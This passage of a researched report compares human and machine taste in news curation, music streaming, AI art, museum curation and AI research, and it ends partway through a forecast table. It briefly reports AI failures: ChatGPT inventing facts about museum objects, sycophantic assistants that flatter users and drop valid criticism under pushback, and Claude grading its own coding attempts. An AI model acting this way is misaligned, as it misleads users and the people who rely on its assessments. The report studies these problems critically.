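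An editor can also have the judge make a shortlist, then choose from it herself. Suppose the judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with true quality, the editor's have a correlation of 0.75, and their errors are independent. If the judge cuts 1,000 stories to ten, the shortlisted stories will be about 0.8 standard deviations better than average, and the editor's choice will add about 1.1, for a total gain of 1.9. She would gain 1.15 by choosing from ten random stories, and the judge would gain 0.97 by choosing alone from all 1,000.

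Shortlisting also selects less strongly for high judge scores, because a story only has to reach the top hundredth instead of coming first. The editor's contribution depends on the ten stories being different from each other. If they are all versions of the same ghost story, her taste will add almost nothing.

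## Automated curation of news, music and art

In the shortlist described above, software narrows the field and a person makes the final choice. Some news sites do the reverse, with editors choosing the stories and software deciding which ones each reader sees first. Music services pass songs back and forth between editors and algorithms. In an art project called Botto, a model discards tens of thousands of pictures a week before people vote on the rest. Most results from these projects are counts of clicks, subscriptions, plays or votes, which measure what attracted people but are weak evidence of quality.

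### An editor against an algorithm

The most careful comparison is in *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021), which reports an experiment on one of Germany's largest news sites, with more than 20 million visitors a month. From December 2017 to May 2018, each time a reader opened the homepage, the site randomly showed one of two versions of its list of about 80 articles. In one, a human editor had ordered the whole list. In the other, the editor's first three articles stayed in place and an algorithm chose the fourth from the rest.

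The algorithm used a method that Google engineers had developed for Google News. It estimated how likely the reader was to click on articles about each of many narrow topics, then moved up an article on the topic with the highest estimate. The estimate combined the reader's past clicks with what everyone else was reading at the time, so for a new reader it depended entirely on what others were reading.

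| Visits compared | Clicks on the fourth article, algorithm relative to editor |
|---|---|
| All visits, simple average | −1.1% |
| Each reader's visits compared with the same reader's other visits | about +4% |
| Readers with about 50 earlier visits | +18.5% |
| Six days when the algorithm had no new personal data | −11% |

The first two rows differ partly because the simple average includes people who visited only once, about whom the algorithm had no information, while the comparison of readers with themselves leaves them out. Even in that comparison, the gain was small in absolute terms. The fourth article received about 27 clicks per thousand visits, so a 4% rise added roughly one click per thousand.

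The editor did better for readers with up to three earlier visits. The algorithm did better from about five visits, and its lead stopped growing at around 50. The algorithm also needed fresh data. When a coding error cut off new personal data for six days in January 2018, its picks fell behind the editor's, though by less for readers with a long history on the site.

Editors also did better than the algorithm when the news was surprising. On days when talks to form a German government took an unexpected turn, or German athletes won gold at the Winter Olympics, readers clicked less on the algorithm's picks in politics and sport. The algorithm updated its predictions once a day, which may have been too slow for such stories. It may also have lacked the knowledge editors use to recognise an important event unlike any in the click record.

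Claussen and colleagues measured success in clicks. They argue this is reasonable because the site earned most of its money from advertising, and because the subjects editors put on the homepage closely matched those readers clicked on. The measure still favours the algorithm. An editor who sometimes gives the fourth place to a worthy but unpopular story deliberately gives up clicks, which counts as a failure in the experiment.

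One measured drawback was narrower reading. When the algorithm chose the fourth article, each reader's clicks on it became about 6% more concentrated in a few subjects, according to an index that economists use for market concentration. The narrowing increased as people returned to the site, and it was greatest among those whose reading was already narrow.

The financial stakes were modest too. If the whole page gained as much as the fourth place did, the site would earn about $18,000 more a month, compared with about $7,200 for a data scientist to run the system. In *The Editor and the Algorithm*, the published version of the study, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) calculate that the best combination of editor and algorithm could raise clicks by up to 13%. In either case, the algorithm chooses among 80 articles that journalists have written and editors have already judged fit for the homepage.

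### A newspaper that automates most of its pages

*The Globe and Mail*, a Canadian national newspaper, gave software control of much more of the page. Every ten minutes, its system, Sophi, examines all the paper's stories and rearranges the website. Sophi places 99% of the content, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Sophi Automation*, the newspaper's own account of the project, which won a prize for technical innovation. The system measures a story's value by how much it helps to keep and win subscribers, encourage people to register and sell advertising, so a story that draws many passing visitors doesn't automatically rise to the top.

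Editors still choose the most visible stories, which are the top three groups on the homepage and the business page, and they can override Sophi anywhere else. They also taught it which stories suit each page and which are unsuitable, and they set limits on the mix. WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers, gives the examples of at most four articles on politics and two on sport.

The newspaper handed over these decisions gradually. According to Digiday, Sophi at first only advised staff on which stories to put behind the paywall. It then began making the decisions itself, starting with the third of stories that attracted the least traffic. Before Sophi took over the homepage, an editor received two snapshots every ten minutes, one showing the page as people had arranged it.

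In a test, homepage visitors clicked on stories at a 17% higher rate with Sophi's arrangement than with the editors'. Mather Economics' *The Globe and Mail and Sophi Automation*, a vendor case study, reports that the rate of gaining new subscribers rose by more than 10%. These gains are larger than the German site's average, and Sophi controlled far more of the page. But the figures come from organisations with an interest in Sophi's success, because the *Globe* set up a subsidiary to sell it to other publishers.

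The *Globe*'s wider financial claims are harder to check because the newspaper is privately owned and publishes no accounts. In Review of Journalism's *Sophi's Choice*, it says that its ratio of subscription to advertising revenue moved from 30:70 to 65:35 over several years. Chris Waddell, a journalism professor, points out in the same article that the *Globe*'s business section has almost no competition in Canada and that companies buy subscriptions for their staff, both of which would help it keep subscribers with or without Sophi.

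Sophi's data also influenced what the newspaper produced. At a meeting in 2017, the figures showed that readers wanted more opinion pieces than the *Globe* was publishing, so its managers created a weekend opinion section and doubled the team. Such figures can reveal a shortage of something the newspaper already prints, but not demand for a kind of journalism it has never tried.

There is little evidence on quality. Gabe Gonda, a manager at the *Globe* who later worked for Sophi, says that the newspaper's 20-month investigation into how police handle sexual assault cases received a "massive" score, so in that case the commercial measure matched journalistic merit. The *Globe* also reports that in a year no reader complained or asked whether a computer was running the site. Readers would notice an absurd page, but they wouldn't know if the system had left out a good story.

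### From playlist editors to algorithms

Streaming services began hiring large numbers of playlist editors around 2014. People working in the music industry in 2017 and 2018 described how these editors and the services' algorithms divided the work of placing new songs. An editor would add a song to a playlist such as Spotify's New Music Friday and choose its position. During the first week, the service recorded how often people played, skipped, finished and saved the song. From the second week, algorithms used those figures to decide where the song went next, including whether it appeared in personalized playlists.

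Editors could see the same figures. One who worked at Google Play Music attributed 10% of his choices to personal taste, 40% to editorial considerations and 50% to algorithmic suggestions. Algorithms also relied on human judgment. Spotify's personalised playlist, Discover Weekly, drew partly on what critics and bloggers had written about music. This mixing makes it hard to tell how good either the editors or the algorithms would have been alone.

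The figures also partly measured the editor's own decision, since a song may have done well in its first week because an editor put it near the top of a playlist. In the Music Lab experiment, listing songs by popularity made their success more unequal, and a high place on a playlist probably has a similar effect. Radio programmers then looked at streaming numbers before choosing what to play, which could extend the advantage.

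Engagement measures can also be manipulated. One promoter offered an artist's fans a prize for correctly counting how often a particular word occurred in a new song. Fans replayed the song to get the count, and the extra plays led the algorithms to add it to more playlists the following week.

### Deezer and the flood of AI music

The relay depended on a supply of songs made by people, which AI music generators have since changed. The French streaming service Deezer received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025, a tenth of its uploads, and almost 75,000 a day in April 2026, according to its *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports nearly 90,000 a day in July, more than half of all uploads on peak days.

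Deezer responded by applying a rule instead of judging each song. It labels tracks that its software identifies as fully AI-generated and keeps them out of recommendations and editors' playlists. In July 2026, it announced that it would delete AI tracks used for fraud and AI tracks that nobody had streamed for six months. The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand* reports that the exclusion also covers charts, and that from December listeners would be able to remove AI tracks from their search results.

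The detector looks for traces that music generators leave in the sound, which people usually cannot hear. By Deezer's figures, it misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. On a day with 90,000 of each, it would miss about 180 and wrongly flag fewer than nine. It is accurate because whether a track came from a music generator is a factual question. It treats brilliant and dull AI songs the same, and dull human songs remain eligible for recommendation.

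AI tracks account for 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. If 85% are fake, genuine listening to AI music makes up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams on Deezer. Fraudsters use automated playback to collect royalties. The Decoder's *The flood of AI music* describes a man in North Carolina who pleaded guilty to collecting more than $8 million with hundreds of thousands of AI songs and automated streams.

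Deezer attributes that small share to keeping the tracks out of recommendations, so it is not a reliable measure of what listeners think of the music. Evidence from other services suggests that people do listen to AI songs. Among more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from elsewhere in October 2026, 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their library, although 74% of streaming users in a survey believed they had none in their playlists. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, says that people replay AI songs they like as they would any other but feel much less attached to the artists.

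Deezer also commissioned a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, in which 97% could not tell AI music from human music after hearing two AI songs and one real one. If they had to label all three songs correctly, random guessing would succeed one time in eight, so a 3% success rate is worse than chance. The chosen songs may have been misleading. The test measured whether people could identify the source of the songs, so it doesn't show which ones they thought were better.

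Other services treat AI music differently. Bandcamp bans it, and Apple Music relies on labels and distributors to declare it. *Deezer will now let users fully exclude AI-generated music* (McKerrell, 2026) reports that Qobuz, another French service, began labelling it in the autumn of 2026. Under each of these policies, people decided in advance, for millions of songs, whether AI music belongs on the service, which is a question of editorial taste.

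### Botto

The artist Mario Klingemann designed Botto to make and sell pictures with as little human guidance as possible. The system generates up to 70,000 images a week from prompts assembled from random words and phrases. A taste model then selects 350 of them. Holders of the project's cryptocurrency vote by choosing between pairs of images, and Botto auctions the weekly winner as a digital collectible.

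According to Botto's documentation, its taste model tries to predict how the community will vote, and 500 votes from separate people influence its training more than 2,000 votes from one person. The votes also adjust the prompts. The training doesn't take into account which image won or its sale price. Some of the 350 images are deliberately unlike earlier ones so that the style doesn't become too narrow.

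Price can still influence which pictures are chosen, through the voters. *Botto* (Klingemann, Hudson and Epstein, 2022) explains that the project first used its income to buy its own currency and take it out of circulation, to raise the value of what voters held. This gave voters a reason to choose pictures that would sell. Klingemann acknowledged the conflict to Fortune (2025), asking whether people vote by personal taste or for what they think will sell. A model trained to copy their votes learns from both motives but can't separate them.

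By late 2022, Botto had sold 42 works for about $2.5 million. The sales show that the system can find buyers, but not how well it chooses, because buyers were also paying for the novelty of a machine artist and perhaps for Klingemann's reputation. A better test would compare these prices with those of images picked at random from the 70,000 and auctioned under the same name.

Voters never see the 199 in every 200 images that the taste model rejects, so they cannot correct its worst mistakes. By January 2025, it had rejected more than four million images. Estorick (2026), in an essay for a book that Botto's own organisation published, reports that the winning pictures became less varied in colour and showed fewer human figures during the first year. This partly resembles the homogenisation seen when models choose among their own outputs, though here people were also voting. Estorick also warns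 that wealthy holders could dominate, since voting power is for sale.

People still make many of the surrounding decisions. The community can pick one of ten themes the system proposes or choose to have no theme. Community members also choose the text that accompanies each work from five to ten machine-written versions, correcting only typos and punctuation. Only Klingemann works on the AI code and adjusts how the votes affect training. He and his co-authors caution that describing such a machine as an artist can hide the large human role in it.

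### An exhibition chosen by ChatGPT

In 2023, curators at the Nasher Museum of Art at Duke University in North Carolina asked ChatGPT to organise an exhibition from the museum's collection of about 14,000 objects. *Curatorial Chatbot*, the curators' account published by the American Alliance of Museums, says they wanted to give ChatGPT as much control as possible. When they asked for themes that would interest a university museum, it repeatedly suggested dreams, the subconscious, utopia and dystopia, which the curators adopted. ChatGPT then selected 21 works and suggested where to place them.

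The process took six months of staff time. A student on the project told Duke Today (2023) that ChatGPT claimed to know the museum's objects when it had no access to them, and made up information about them. The team gave it access by converting the collection records into numerical representations, but it still produced false information. Artdaily's *Museum curators evaluate AI threat by giving it the reins* reports that the finished show included questionable choices, wrong titles and inaccurate texts.

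Because the curators held back, the exhibition is better evidence of what ChatGPT would choose than of what curators and software could achieve together. It also used a 2023 model, and newer ones would probably invent fewer facts. Fewer invented facts wouldn't show whether the 21 works belonged in the same exhibition. To test that, curators would have to make their own selection from the same collection, and judges would have to compare the two without knowing who made each.

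Dataland, a museum of AI art that opened in Los Angeles in 2026, used a human jury to choose the artists for its first residency. Google's *4 artists debut works from our first Dataland residency* says that the jury picked four from more than 500 applicants. The jury included senior curators from New York's Museum of Modern Art and London's Serpentine gallery, a critic, an architect and three Google employees. The artists then spent six months developing new work, so the jury had to judge what each applicant might make with the time and money, and clicks and votes on finished pictures offer little help with that.

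## Arguments for and against machines matching human taste

The newspapers, music services and museums in the previous section mostly left editorial decisions to people. This may be because machines cannot make those decisions well, because companies have no reason to build ones that can, or because audiences want a person to choose however good the machine is. Essays on AI and taste often treat evidence for one of these explanations as evidence for the others. A better model would weaken the first explanation, but it would not change what customers pay for or whether they want a person to choose.

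### One more skill to learn

In the essay that reported Claude's suggestions for next research steps, Anthropic proposes that research taste may be one more thing that AI systems fail at for a time and then get good at. The essay compares it with explaining why a joke is funny, reasoning about what other people believe and solving linguistic riddles, which language models once did badly. Anthropic says every capability it can measure has followed this pattern so far, including loosely defined ones such as code quality. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, though Claude also judged whether the attempts succeeded.

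Models did acquire the skills in these examples, and people mostly agree on what counts as doing them well. Nearly anyone can tell a correct explanation of a joke from a wrong one, so developers know what to train towards. Journal reviewers and designers often disagree about what is good, which makes taste harder to teach and progress harder to see. Anthropic also describes a future in which more computing power and data do not give models the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and further progress has to wait for a new idea. It considers that future unlikely.

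The results in earlier sections fit Anthropic's curve for only some kinds of judgement. Newer models propose better next steps in a research session, where the rest of the session helps show which step was better. The results show no such trend in judging AI safety proposals or prose. A small model from 2025 scored higher than Claude Opus 5 on the proposals, and GPT-5.2 may have done no better than chance on the prose.

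### What the record of human choices contains

Leif Weatherby told Nguyen that language models already contain human judgements of taste. If so, taste may not be a separate skill that they still have to learn. Weatherby attributes the idea that judgement is the last thing only humans can do to anxiety among industry leaders, whose products are taking over skilled work. That anxiety may explain why the idea is popular, but it doesn't make the idea false. Nguyen points out that many people in the industry expect AI to write novels, which requires both taste and technique, yet believe that taste is irreplaceable.

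The social science experiments give Weatherby some support. General models with no special training could usually identify which of two management pitches came from the better journal, and a small model learned the field's grading scale from a few thousand examples. So little training was probably enough only because the model had already absorbed much of what it needed.

Rowe distinguishes learning a person's usual picks from judging whether they deserve repeating. The distinction is a problem for this view, because a magazine editor's record doesn't show a model which of her choices were bad. Rowe considers the objection that an AI system could question her choices, and replies that somebody would still have to decide what counts as good taste and that the final evaluation would remain hers. Rowe's reply addresses who has authority but not who judges better, since she could use her final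 say to overrule software that was right.

Rowe's objection is weaker for models trained on criticism than for AI judges trained only on votes, acceptances or citations. Critics argue that a prize went to the wrong book or that an admired style has gone stale, so a model trained on their writing has seen people evaluate choices as well as make them.

In research, a model can also learn from how projects turned out. A small model described in an earlier section got better at choosing research directions after training on cases where one direction had failed and another had succeeded, so it was not learning from anyone's preferences. For a short story, the nearest thing to an outcome is its reputation several decades later, which comes too late for an editor who needs to train a model to judge stories now.

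### Practice and failure

In *But where does taste come from?*, Lemmer-Webber (2026) argues that people develop taste by making things. They try something and find they dislike it, or have a lucky accident, or work around a weakness until it becomes a style. Steve Jobs and the record producer Rick Rubin are famous for their taste and not for doing the work themselves, but Lemmer-Webber argues that they were choosing among practitioners who had exceptional taste of their own, whereas someone who directs a language model is directing an average. Kompella, in *We are all now editors, curators, critics*, also traces taste to years of exposure, failure and revision.

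This is a plausible account of how people acquire taste, but it doesn't rule out other ways. By Lemmer-Webber's own description, Rubin and Jobs had strong taste without being practitioners. The small model that beat journal editors at predicting where management articles had appeared had never run a study.

*Reinforcement learning agency and taste*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more technical version of the argument. People usually explain that models do better at proofs and code than at writing because a program can check proofs and code. The post puts more weight on how much control a model has over what it explores before it receives feedback. Models practise and fail during training, but they mostly try things that their earlier training on existing text made likely. If this is right, the lack of useful practice is a weakness of current training methods, which developers may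 be able to change.

The artist Ahmad Moussa (2026) writes in *LLMs don't have Taste Buds* that he can hardly put into words the taste he has developed by making things, and that he struggles to work with AI agents because they need instructions before he knows what he wants. An experiment reported in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) partly supports his account. A language model interviewed people about what they liked in images, and the system used the interviews to predict their ratings. It predicted the ratings more accurately than humans did, but preferences that people could not put into words remained difficult to capture.

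However, people can reveal such preferences by choosing between options. *Taste Is Not a Moat* recommends having an AI present 10 to 15 pairs of options and ask which is better and why. Its author, a software developer, also compares their own drafts with an AI's and notes each point where something feels wrong, even if the reason is hard to name. The quantum researchers' opposing preferences also emerged after 15 comparisons each. An artist's taste may take far more comparisons to learn, but a person's inability to explain a preference doesn't prevent a model from learning it.

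Lemmer-Webber also warns that using generative AI weakens a person's taste. Her example is a blogger whose essay on taste struck readers as machine-written. The blogger admitted that a year of reading AI text every day had changed how they wrote. This is a single case, but if the effect is common, machines could catch up with human taste partly because human taste is getting worse. A test that compares models with today's experts would count that decline as progress by the models.

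### A target that moves

*Taste Is Not a Moat* mainly argues that taste resembles what investors call alpha, a return above the market's. Taste is valuable only relative to what everyone else gets by default, and AI companies raise that default every few months. The selection formula from earlier shows how quickly the advantage can shrink. If an editor whose ratings correlate at 0.75 with quality picks the best of ten stories, her pick is on average 0.69 standard deviations better than that of a judge model with a correlation of 0.3. If the model improves to 0.6, her lead falls to 0.23. If the improved model also reads 1,000 stories while she reads ten, its pick is better than hers by 0.79.

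The essay's evidence is weaker than its argument. It mentions consumers who rated AI marketing copy above copy by professionals, and listeners who could not tell AI music from human music. These results concern how well machines make things, and don't show that a machine would choose the best of a hundred advertisements.

The essay also assumes that the standard stays still while the models approach it, but fashion rewards moving away from whatever has become common. henryaj borrows an explanation from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which the upper class adopts a new style to avoid looking like the classes below, then moves on once they copy it. Web designers similarly abandon an effect that looked fresh on a few sites once it turns up everywhere. If part of a choice's value comes from how few people have made it, a model that recommends the same thing to millions removes that part of its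 value. A magazine with millions of readers has the same problem, which its editors handle by changing their recommendations before readers move on.

If the fashion argument is right, a model trained on past choices should do badly on new work. The results so far are mixed. Scientific Judge kept its accuracy on later papers, but their fields were still applying much the same standards. When journals became more competitive, the management model trained on older articles did worse than one trained on recent articles. Models can therefore follow a change in taste if people keep supplying recent choices. Neither result shows whether a model could pick work that people reject now but will admire later.

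Some evidence suggests that current systems would struggle to match human taste. *The Basic B\*\*\* Effect* (2025), one of the more direct tests, had people and AI agents acting for them choose from the same lists of 150 options. Handing the choice to agents made the selections less diverse and less distinctive, where distinctiveness meant choosing things that few others chose.

*Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) reports that novelty was the most central and stable part of how six language models evaluated creativity, while usefulness mattered less. But a fashion designer also has to predict which new designs people will be wearing in three years, which is harder than wanting something new, and models used as judges have tended to overrate ideas that merely sound novel.

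### How much work needs editorial taste

Henryaj concedes that models have not caught up with leading fashion designers or editorial directors, but argues that few jobs are like theirs. In this view, most professional writing needs only competent execution for a known purpose, such as a slide deck that follows the company's guidelines, and models already have that kind of craft taste. One creative director with Claude might therefore do the work of a director and three juniors. Because readers' attention is limited, the world won't need enough additional directors to offset the lost junior jobs.

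There is stronger evidence that AI systems can match people at making creative work than at judging it. Experts preferred fine-tuned models' literary imitations to those of trained writers, but most models used as judges struggled to tell competent designs apart. A company that lets the same system make and approve its slides would be relying on the system's weaker ability for the approval.

Henryaj gives no figures for how much paid work needs only craft taste, and most jobs involve both craft and editorial taste. By henryaj's definition, deciding what to emphasise in a report and what to cut is editorial taste, so someone who prepares slides uses it whenever she drops a chart. A mediocre decision there may do little harm, which would make automation attractive even if the machine's taste didn't match hers.

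If Lemmer-Webber is right that taste comes from practice, losing the juniors would also mean losing future directors. The default would then set the standard for more and more work, because fewer people would have learned to see what was wrong with it.

### Whether companies will build a judge that refuses

In November 2026, the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge published an essay that defines taste by what a person rejects. Someone with good taste finds most things intolerable and does not give way when others object. Tolstoy, for example, read Shakespeare's best plays many times, and his revulsion only grew. AI companies earn money from assistants that suit everybody, and an assistant that despised its users' favourite films would lose users. The essayist therefore expects companies to keep their models agreeable, leaving them without any stable preferences.

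As evidence, the essayist describes sending the essay to Claude Fable 5.2, which found five flaws and conceded on all five after some argument. This is one conversation, and only the essayist judged whether Fable 5.2 was right to concede.

Experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of AI to flatter and agree with users, partly support the commercial argument. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

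People also seem to want only so much flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), users showed no demand for a model more sycophantic than the standard one, perhaps because companies had already adjusted their models to users' liking. All three studies tested conversation and advice, so they provide little evidence about what people want from a critic. But 45% of the people offered three styles chose one of the other two, which is a large market for a company selling a less agreeable product.

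The bigger gap in the commercial argument is that many AI judges never talk to a customer. A model that sorts a magazine's submissions has no contact with the writers it turns down, and the magazine is paying for it to reject work. Similarly, Botto's taste model rejects nearly every image it evaluates without offending anyone. The essayist also grants that AI is not inherently incapable of discernment and blames the companies. One reader replied that the essay had in effect explained how to give AI taste, which was to let it be opinionated.

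An opinionated model would still need stable opinions. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose among options with no right answer. The models had strong, reproducible preferences, but apparently trivial changes to the question could alter them radically. The preferences also shifted in unexpected ways when models both listed the options and ranked them, as they do in many automated systems. A publisher can get consistent verdicts by always asking the same question, but those verdicts then partly reflect the taste of whoever worded it.

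The difficulty of testing for taste may hold companies back more than customers' feelings do. In the discussion of *Taste: Can AI models judge AI safety research proposals?*, one of the benchmark's makers says that tests of research taste are easier to build around a clear metric than around human preferences. The same person expects developers to build such tests and train towards them by default, and expects models to improve as a result. Judgement of which story to print has no clear metric, so it would be among the last kinds of taste that developers test and train for. Companies can easily measure what holds people's attention, but Kompella complains that platforms already select for engagement instead of quality.

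### Whether audiences want a person to choose

In a 2026 survey of 1,500 American country music fans, 57% preferred playlists chosen by people and 10% preferred AI-generated ones, according to Media Confidential's *CRS* (2026). Radio Ink's *Study* reports that the preference held across age groups, including 18 to 24. All the respondents listened to the radio regularly, and the radio industry presented the results as a selling point, so the figures probably overstate the preference among music listeners in general. Eight in ten respondents also used streaming services, which rely heavily on algorithms.

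People's stated preference for human selection can differ from their choices. In *Vis Ex Machina* (2021), participants initially said they preferred chart recommendations from people. When they had to choose between a "Human-Curated" panel and an "Algorithmically-Generated" one, they split evenly, and only 58% of those who had preferred human recommendations chose the human panel.

Attitudes also depend on what the machine is choosing. Reuters Institute's *How audiences think about news personalisation in the AI era* (2025) describes a survey in 27 markets in which majorities were comfortable with automated selection of music and online television, and close to half with automated selection of news. Some of those who objected thought the software chose badly, a problem that better software could fix. Others feared missing important stories, and some simply did not want anyone choosing their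 news for them, an objection that applies to human editors as well. A few respondents trusted algorithms more than editors, whom they considered biased.

People are much less willing to let machines make the news than to let them select it. *What the public wants* reports that only 12% of people are comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 62% for news made entirely by people. Most recent experiments on acceptance vary whether a person or a machine made a work, so they may exaggerate how much people mind a machine that only selected it.

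Experiments show that listeners' beliefs about who composed a piece strongly affect how they respond to it. In research by Sarah Wu and Kevin Holmes, described in Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*, an AI label reduced listeners' engagement even when a person had composed the music. Wu and Holmes suggest that listeners sense less intention to communicate in music they think a machine composed. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), participants strongly opposed to AI in music still preferred the AI-generated piece 66.7% of the time when they believed a person had composed it.

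Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 unlabelled pictures was human-made or AI-generated, then named a favourite. The typical respondent got 60% right. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The gap was about as large for AI-generated favourites as for human-made ones.

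Respondents who most disliked AI art chose an AI-generated favourite 47% of the time, compared with 60% for those who liked it most. Whatever their opinion of AI art, between a third and two-fifths of respondents chose an AI-generated favourite that they believed a person had made. They named their favourite after judging all 50 pictures, so it isn't clear whether they liked a picture because they thought a person had made it, or the reverse. Chen and colleagues found the same association in an earlier experiment, in which 230 people rated each poem before guessing who had written it, so question order cannot fully explain the association.

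To test directly whether people value human selection for its own sake, researchers could give two groups the same playlist and tell only one that an editor had chosen it. The radio survey suggests what that group might be responding to. Four in ten fans said a sense of community set radio apart from streaming, and a third named local personalities. A program that picked the same songs as a good presenter would not give listeners that community or those personalities.

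Outside radio, audiences often don't know who made a selection. Front pages and playlists rarely name their editor, and readers of *The Globe and Mail* did not ask who edited its front page. If people treat selections as they treat pictures, those who enjoy a selection will tend to assume that a person made it. Resistance to machine selection would then depend less on how well the machine chooses than on whether anyone tells the audience that a machine chose.

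## Forecasts and the milestones that would show the shift

Few people who argue about machine taste attach dates to their claims. The main exception is research taste in AI, because AI companies hope to automate their own research and forecasters want to know when they will succeed. The dates in these forecasts moved several years closer during 2026. Forecasts about books, music and art are fewer and vaguer, and the prizes and chart places that AI work has won are weaker evidence of taste than they seem.

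### Research taste as a number

The fullest forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a mathematical model of how AI could speed up AI research. In the model, coding skill determines how fast a company can set up experiments, and research taste determines how much it gains from each one. The group uses "taste" to mean how well someone sets research directions, selects experiments and learns from the results.

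The median researcher at a company has a taste of 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has a taste of 3.7, so one experiment of her choosing is worth 3.7 of the median researcher's. The relation between the two is exponential:

value per experiment = 3.7^(standard deviations above the median / 3.1)

Each standard deviation therefore multiplies the value by about 1.5, and a researcher two deviations above the median has a taste of 2.3. The figure of 3.7 is the forecasters' own estimate, and one of them, Eli Lifland, raised his to 4 during 2026. Taste then multiplies everything else the company does:

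research effort = average taste × experiment throughput

The number of experiments a company can run depends on both coding labour and computing power, and more of one only partly makes up for a shortage of the other. Once AI systems write all the code, computing power becomes the limit, and better taste is the main way to learn more from the same chips.

In the model, AI systems replace every researcher whose taste they exceed. The average taste of a human team is about 1.09, because a few excellent researchers pull it above the median. If an AI system with median taste replaces everyone in the lower half, the average rises only to about 1.23, a gain of 12%. If the system matches the best researcher in a thousand, the average rises to about 3.7, more than triple the human team's.

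The forecasters assume that AI taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles. Effective compute is the computing power a company would need to train an equally capable AI system with today's methods, so it grows when companies buy more chips or improve their software. The forecasters had no past data on AI taste to extrapolate, so they estimated this rate from how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on various other measures.

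Better taste improves the software, and better software produces a system with better taste. Against this, ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Suppose taste doubles *m* times for each doubling of software efficiency, and the effort needed for the same percentage gain doubles β times. With throughput fixed:

growth rate of software efficiency ∝ efficiency^(*m* − β)

If *m* is larger than β, progress speeds itself up without extra chips, which the group calls a taste-only singularity. With Lifland's median settings in December 2025, each doubling of research speed instead took 20% longer than the one before. But the settings are uncertain, and in 38% of simulations the doublings got shorter. In 17%, each took at most about 0.7 times as long as the last. At that rate, if the first doubling took a year, all the later ones would happen within the next 2.3 years, though a physical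 limit would stop the process at some point.

### Objections to the curve

The formula gives a researcher nine standard deviations above the median a taste of nearly 50, and one critic doubted that anyone can know whether such a researcher's ideas would be that much better. The forecasters reply that the full model has a ceiling, which bends the curve down. For the human range, they cite a survey that roughly fits an exponential, but it had only 12 respondents and they advise treating it with great caution. The same critic thinks that averaging taste across everyone undervalues the few best people, who can set the direction for a whole laboratory. If so, replacing the lower half of a team would matter even less than the 12% above suggests, and matching the best few would matter more.

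The borrowed slope is a bigger weakness, because AI may acquire taste more slowly than the skills used to estimate that slope. Some direct evidence came in 2026, when early results from P-Zero Research showed Claude Opus 5 matching human experts at choosing experiments on tasks with a checkable score. Lifland made his slope about 10% steeper in response. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo was already using a slope 30% steeper than Lifland's new one.

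Baig and colleagues distinguish taste where results are easy to verify from taste where they are hard to verify, and the new evidence covers only the first kind. On their benchmark of safety proposals, which are hard to verify, Opus 5 did no better than guessing. The forecast uses one number for both kinds of taste. That may work for much AI research, where the goal is often a higher score, but it works much less well for choosing which goals to pursue.

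*LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste*, the post that introduced TastyBench, makes a related distinction between strategic taste, which is choosing the problem to work on, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. The AI Futures Project's definition covers both. Most of the measured improvement, including Claude's better suggestions for next steps in research sessions, is tactical. A company could use these gains to make good choices within a project that was not worth pursuing.

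Other critics doubt that taste follows from computing power. *You Can't Skip Exploration* treats research as exploration, and says its output depends on how many experiments people run, how much they learn from each and how well they plan what to explore. On a similar view, taste comes from experience of particular experiments and loses value as research moves into unfamiliar territory, so an AI system would have to keep relearning it. This would slow progress, though a company that runs thousands of experiments a day might provide the experience quickly. Human researchers with coding agents also run more experiments than before, so the people AI has to match may be improving too.

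### How the dates moved

The forecasters' main milestone for taste is the superhuman AI researcher, a system that matches the best human researcher's research taste and could replace a company's whole research staff. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for it was 2031. By August 2026, he gave it even odds of arriving before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought it likely in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much. Kokotajlo's date had moved about four years earlier in less than eleven months.

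AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an earlier milestone, an automated coder that could replace a company's software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The November change rested mainly on a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that its AI progress was running at about twice the historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert to a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times (2^0.8). METR's range converts to a speed-up of between 1.2 and 2.4 times. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November.

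Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
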